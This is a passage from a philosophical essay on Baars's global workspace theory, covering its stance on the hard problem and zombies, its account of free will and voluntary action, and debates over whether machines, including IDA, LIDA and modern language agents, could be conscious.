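In 2005 Ramsøy offered Baars almost exactly this choice, asking whether the spread of information through the brain is consciousness itself or only gives other areas access to something already conscious. Baars replied that the brain probably has several mechanisms for consciousness, as it does for learning and emotion, and that it was too early to expect any theory to give sufficient conditions. He said physicists had been working on gravity for four centuries and still didn't have them. This is sensible advice about research, but it doesn't answer Ramsøy's question, because even a complete list of sufficient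 conditions wouldn't tell us whether meeting them is consciousness or produces it.

On balance, Baars's words favour identity, and he would probably have told Blackmore that zombies can't exist. He seems to be a type-B materialist who never quite states the identity his position needs.

Speaking to Ramsøy, Baars praised the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's model of how the brain might broadcast information. Shanahan (2005) takes a more philosophical approach to the hard problem, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on private language to deny that the distinction between inner experience and outer fact marks a real division in the world. If he is right, the hard problem is not separate from the easy ones. A defender of workspace theory could use this argument, but Baars preferred to wait for evidence.

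### The two teams

Blackmore thinks the major theories differ most clearly over whether consciousness is something extra. Chalmers and Penrose expect something to be left over once scientists have explained vision, memory, learning and the rest, but the Churchlands, Dennett and Crick deny this. Dennett had made himself captain of an "A team" that included the Churchlands, against a "B team" of Chalmers and Searle.

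The teams are less united than this suggests. Penrose thinks that human understanding goes beyond computation, but in the interview that Bryant quotes, he says his argument doesn't show that understanding is "something unphysical". He thinks the missing ingredient involves quantum mechanics, so better physics might supply it. Chalmers doesn't think any physical theory could do that alone, because physical theories describe only structure and how it changes.

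On the other side, Patricia Churchland told Blackmore that consciousness is like any other scientific problem and will yield to patient research. Paul Churchland said that an experience simply is a pattern of activity in neurons. O'Regan called the hard problem a pseudo-problem, because he thinks experiences are things that brains do, not things that correlate with brain activity. Crick thought zombies were a contradiction in terms, Varela found the idea absurd, and Stoerig couldn't stand them. Koch had been more cautious in 1992, when he told the magazine *Discover* that subjective feelings "may not have a scientific solution".

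Baars is closest to Patricia Churchland, since both trust ordinary research to make the problem manageable. He fits less well with Dennett, who says that only the functions need explaining. Baars can't easily say this, because he regarded people's own experience as part of his evidence and wrote in 1997 that "it is our inner life that counts for most of us".

### Baars's later answer

In 1996 Baars tried to show what was wrong with the hard problem, but he later became more dismissive. In *On Consciousness*, a *Scientific American* interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman about Baars's 2019 book, he apologises to his "friend David Chalmers" and says that the hard problem "has no supportive evidence". He compares asking whether mind or brain comes first to asking about the chicken and the egg. He also calls the hard problem untestable and says he makes a rule of ignoring untestable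 ideas.

Chalmers had faced a similar demand for evidence from Dennett in 1997. He replied that experience is one of the things that need explaining, not something postulated to explain something else, so the hard problem is a question rather than a hypothesis to be tested. Baars could still say that a question isn't worth a scientist's time if nobody can test its answers, which is a defensible choice about what to work on.

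His rule doesn't answer Blackmore's question, though. A zombie would pass every test that a conscious person passes, so no experiment could show whether someone was a zombie. If Baars followed the rule strictly, he would have to ignore the question rather than answer "no".

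## Free will and conscious machines

Blackmore's introduction reports what five interviewees said about free will, but Baars isn't one of them. She also says there that nobody, except perhaps Crick, rejected free will entirely as she does, so presumably Baars didn't either. His 1988 book has a long chapter on voluntary action, which gives a fair idea of what he could have told her.

People who say they have free will may mean that their conscious goals affect what they do, that their choices are uncaused, or just that they feel free when they choose. Baars argues for the first claim and offers a partial explanation of the feeling, and his account does not require uncaused choices.

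### How a conscious goal becomes an action

Baars starts from a passage in which William James lies in bed on a freezing morning, knowing he ought to get up but unable to do it. Then James finds that he has got up, without having won any struggle. For a moment he had stopped thinking about the cold and the warmth, the idea of getting up occurred to him, and no other idea opposed it. This illustrates James's ideomotor theory, in which the idea of an action sets off the action unless a competing idea stops it.

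Baars translates this into his own theory. When someone imagines the taste of a peanut butter sandwich, the brain broadcasts this goal to its unconscious specialists. Some start organising a walk to the kitchen, while others may detect a problem and bring a competing thought to consciousness. If nothing displaces the goal soon enough, unconscious routines carry it out, and the person knows very little about how. Baars points out, for instance, that the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm, though most people believe they are in the hand.

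For Baars, an action is voluntary, or "tacitly edited", if other systems had a chance to flag problems in its conscious parts before it began. A slip of the tongue is involuntary because the speaker would have stopped it given a little more time. Suppose the Reverend Spooner says "our queer old Dean" instead of "our dear old Queen", then repeats the phrase on purpose in the same voice. The two sound identical, but only the first surprises him. Baars also cites a patient whose hand moved when a surgeon stimulated her motor cortex. When asked whether she was moving it, she answered, "No, doctor, you are moving my hand."

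Some of the evidence comes from Baars's own experiments on slips of the tongue. After reading pairs such as "dart board" and "dark bowl", people who have to say "barn door" sometimes say "darn bore". They make far fewer slips that produce nonsense, bad grammar or an embarrassing remark, so something seems to check the words before they come out. In one experiment, the electrical conductivity of people's skin rose sharply when they were about to make a sexual slip, even if they avoided it.

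These results are good evidence for editing, but Baars admits that they don't show that the edited plan was conscious. If the brain can check an unconscious plan just as well, editing doesn't need a conscious broadcast. He has more direct evidence that conscious words affect speech, because people who have just read "terrible error" are more likely to make the slip "bad goof". But by his own contrastive method, he would also need to show that the same words have less effect when people see them unconsciously.

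The best-known challenge to conscious control comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note on a fast clock when they first felt the urge. Brain activity began to build up about half a second before the movement, and roughly a third of a second before the reported urge. Baars replies that consciousness can't always arrive too late, because people often know what they will do seconds or hours in advance, as when someone decides to turn a page and then turns it.

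This is a fair reply to the claim that conscious decisions never come first, but a decision can come before an action without causing it. Baars says it is difficult to be sure that conscious goals trigger actions. Libet's result also bears on Baars's more specific suggestion that the final "go" signal may be conscious, especially when the timing isn't routine, because Libet's participants had to choose when to act.

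### Choosing and feeling free

Baars describes a decision as a vote. The brain broadcasts "Should I?" and "Shouldn't I?", and coalitions of specialists form to support each. The stronger coalition keeps its goal conscious long enough for the routines to act on it. The options may come from hunger, an offer of dessert, or an old conflict between two things the person wants.

Every step in this story can have an ordinary cause. So Baars could agree with Blackmore that everything the body does follows from earlier events, and still say that people have free will. On this view, which philosophers call compatibilism, a choice is free if it comes about in the right way, for example through a process that the person's other goals and beliefs could have stopped. The goals and beliefs of the patient whose hand the surgeon moved could not have stopped the movement. Blackmore could accept this and still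 say that it isn't what most people mean by free will. They would then disagree about what freedom requires, which experiments on slips can't settle.

Baars attributes the feeling of control largely to resistance. He noticed this while typing his book. Normally he was unaware of individual keystrokes, but when the computer was also printing, the letters appeared late and he felt as if he were pushing each one onto the screen. The delay kept his goal conscious for longer, so he was more aware of it.

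Wegner instead thought people feel they caused an action when a matching thought comes just before it and they see no other cause. In a 1999 experiment, he and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One person secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on an object. The other was more likely to feel they had intended the stop if they had heard the object's name a few seconds earlier.

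The experiment shows that people can feel they intended something they didn't do. It doesn't show that conscious goals have no effect when people act for themselves. People may also act on conscious goals without feeling that they chose to. Blackmore reports that her own feeling of making free choices has faded, but on Baars's account her brain could still be broadcasting her goals and checking them for objections.

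### What the other interviewees answered

Oxford University Press says in its press release for the book that the question of free will drew "many conflicted replies", with most people answering both yes and no. Blackmore had expected almost everybody to reject free will intellectually but find it hard to live without. She had seen this in her students, who could find no gap in the chain of causes for a conscious power to act through. Many of them decided to behave "as if" they were free anyway. Wegner and Patricia Churchland proposed the same solution.

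Ramachandran compared free will to the dance of Shiva. Oxford University Press quotes him on the book's back cover as saying that people think they are aloof spectators when they are "just a part of the cosmic ebb and flow". This view rejects a self that stands outside the causes of its actions, and Baars's account doesn't need such a self either.

Greenfield and Searle doubted that anyone could give up the belief in free will. Searle's usual example is a person ordering in a restaurant. A determinist can't tell the waiter that he or she will wait and see what gets ordered, because refusing to choose is also a choice. This is a good argument that people can't deliberate without treating their options as open, but it doesn't show that the options are open. Searle accepted that the freedom we have to presuppose might be an illusion.

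Baars could also have reasonably answered "yes and no", because he clearly thought that conscious goals matter, and his theory gives him no reason to believe in uncaused choices.

### From a speech program to a Navy program

No published account of the interview includes a question about conscious machines, but Blackmore's zombie question comes close to one, because a machine with all of a person's abilities would be either conscious or a zombie. For Baars, the abilities alone wouldn't settle which, because the machine's internal workings also matter. A machine could talk like a person without broadcasting anything.

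Baars's theory draws heavily on Hearsay, a speech-recognition system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s. Hearsay had separate programs for sounds, words and grammar. Each wrote its tentative results to a shared memory called a blackboard, where the other programs could use or correct them.

Baars shows how this works with the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". "I scream" and "ice cream" can sound the same, and speakers leave no gaps between most words. In his imaginary conversation between specialists, the grammar specialist expects a subject at the beginning, so it prefers "I". After "for" it expects a noun, and the vocabulary specialist suggests "ice". Another specialist already suspects a language game, and at the end the face specialist is asked for a small smile. No single specialist could have solved the problem,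 and nobody had to decide in advance which ones would be needed.

Baars regarded broadcasting as at most a necessary condition for consciousness, so he did not have to conclude that Hearsay, which had a shared workspace, was conscious.

Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, implemented a much fuller version of the theory in software. His Intelligent Distribution Agent, or IDA, found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. It exchanged emails with them, searched the vacancies, and weighed their preferences against the Navy's needs. Small programs competed to bring information to the workspace, and IDA broadcast the winner's information to all the others.

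IDA also made decisions as James described. One small program proposed a job, and others could object or propose a different one. If none objected before a timer ran out, IDA offered the sailor the job. By Baars's definition this looks like a voluntary action, at least if the broadcast counts as conscious. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks free will, or consciousness, requires more than his definition includes.

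Franklin's later model, LIDA, adds several kinds of learning and repeats a cycle of perceiving, broadcasting and acting several times a second. In *Consciousness Is Computational*, a 2009 paper in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, Baars and Franklin call an agent functionally conscious if its control system implements global workspace theory and LIDA's cycle. By this standard, people, many animals and some software agents qualify.

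Baars and Franklin are more careful about phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself. They suggest that machines may approach it as engineers add more brain-like features, such as a stable and coherent field of perception. Their argument therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title, because they define functional consciousness in computational terms but don't show that a computation could produce experience.

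### Could a program be enough?

Searle would have rejected even the careful version. In his Chinese room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. People outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the man has everything a computer running the program has and still doesn't understand Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

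Critics dispute that the man's failure to understand Chinese shows that the whole system doesn't understand it. In Baars's terms, the man resembles a single specialist, and nobody expects one specialist to understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that the man must understand anything that goes on inside him, which defenders of the systems reply deny.

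Searle calls the brain a biological machine and allows that an artificial machine might have the same causal powers, and so be conscious. He would object to LIDA that Franklin's additions are just more software, and a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This comparison assumes that consciousness is like wetness. If it is more like calculation, a good enough simulation of a conscious mind would itself be conscious.

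Penrose's argument rests on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Suppose a formal system captured everything mathematicians can establish, and they knew it was consistent. They could then see that its unprovable Gödel statement was true, and would have established something the system couldn't. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding isn't computation, and he thinks understanding requires awareness.

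The argument is weak because it assumes that mathematicians could know the system to be consistent. They make mistakes, and a program that captured their reasoning might be far too complicated for them to check. Their reasoning could then follow a program whose Gödel statement they couldn't recognise as true. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it for reasons like this.

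Block's objection comes closer to Baars's theory. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he imagines the people of China using two-way radios to act out the functional organisation of a mind, while satellites display its current state to everyone. This setup obviously resembles a global workspace. Block strongly doubts that the whole system would have any experiences of its own, and if it didn't, having the right organisation wouldn't be enough for consciousness.

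A functionalist can say that our intuitions about such a strange system are worthless. It is also hard to see how a lump of nerve cells could have experiences, yet it does. Block's example is more convincing as a challenge to explain why organisation should be enough for experience than as a proof that it isn't.

Dennett thought a conscious robot was possible in principle, and in the 1990s he worked with the MIT team building a humanoid robot called Cog. He regarded people as machines made of smaller machines, so he saw no barrier except the engineering difficulty. His opponents dispute the premise that nothing remains to explain once all the functions are in place.

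O'Regan is open to machine minds for a different reason. He thinks feeling the softness of a sponge consists in knowing how it gives way when you press it and being aware of using this skill, so a robot with the same skill and awareness would feel softness too. Someone who believes in zombies will say the robot could have both and still feel nothing. O'Regan's view also gives the body a role that Baars's does not, so a program that had only processed text would be a poor candidate for this kind of feeling.

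### Language models and agents

Researchers now use Baars's theory to assess systems that talk far better than IDA did. A language model's reports about its own experience are weak evidence, because it learned from enormous amounts of text by people describing theirs. Baars relied most on such reports, so without them as good evidence, the system's inner workings become more important.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned several theories of consciousness into a checklist of conditions. The conditions for workspace theory are specialised systems that can work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, a broadcast of its contents to all the specialised systems, and a way for those contents to guide what gets attention next. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no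 obvious technical barrier to building one that met the conditions. Chalmers joined the group for a 2025 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that develops the method.

A language model on its own fits the list only partly. It passes information through a stack of layers, and each layer can use what the earlier ones produced, which is a bit like a broadcast. But it has no obvious narrow stage for which contents compete, and while it is producing a word, its later layers can't send anything back to the earlier ones. The finished word does become input to the first layer. Whether this counts as a broadcast depends on how strictly one reads the theory.

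Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think language agents are much better candidates for consciousness. These programs combine a language model with parts such as a memory, a planner and a way of perceiving their surroundings. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), they discuss agents that other researchers had built to live as characters in a simulated town. They argue that if global workspace theory is true, such agents are already conscious or could become so with modest changes to their architecture.

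The argument works only if the right kind of workspace is enough for consciousness, and Baars never claimed that it is. In his preface to the 2011 edition of his book, he complains that people wrongly credit the theory with a single claim about what consciousness does in the brain. He says it proposes five necessary conditions and that many discussions deal with "only one-fifth of the theory". For example, conscious contents must be both informative and internally consistent.

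An agent that changes its plans after a surprise might meet the condition about informative contents, and engineers could try to meet the others. But Baars says there may be further conditions that nobody understands yet, so for now his theory can give reasons to doubt that a particular machine is conscious but can't establish that it is.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who also worked on the 2023 checklist, has more basic doubts. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), he questions whether workspace theory is true even of people, who may have faint experiences of things they aren't attending to, such as the pressure of their shoes. Even if it is, it might not be true of every possible conscious being. He expects that we will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that we won't be able to tell which theories are right.

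Baars was more hopeful in the 2011 preface. He expected science to discover eventually what consciousness is. "As in any other field of science," he wrote, "we will know when we know." He also praised Franklin's team for its model of human cognition, but he did not say that the model was conscious.
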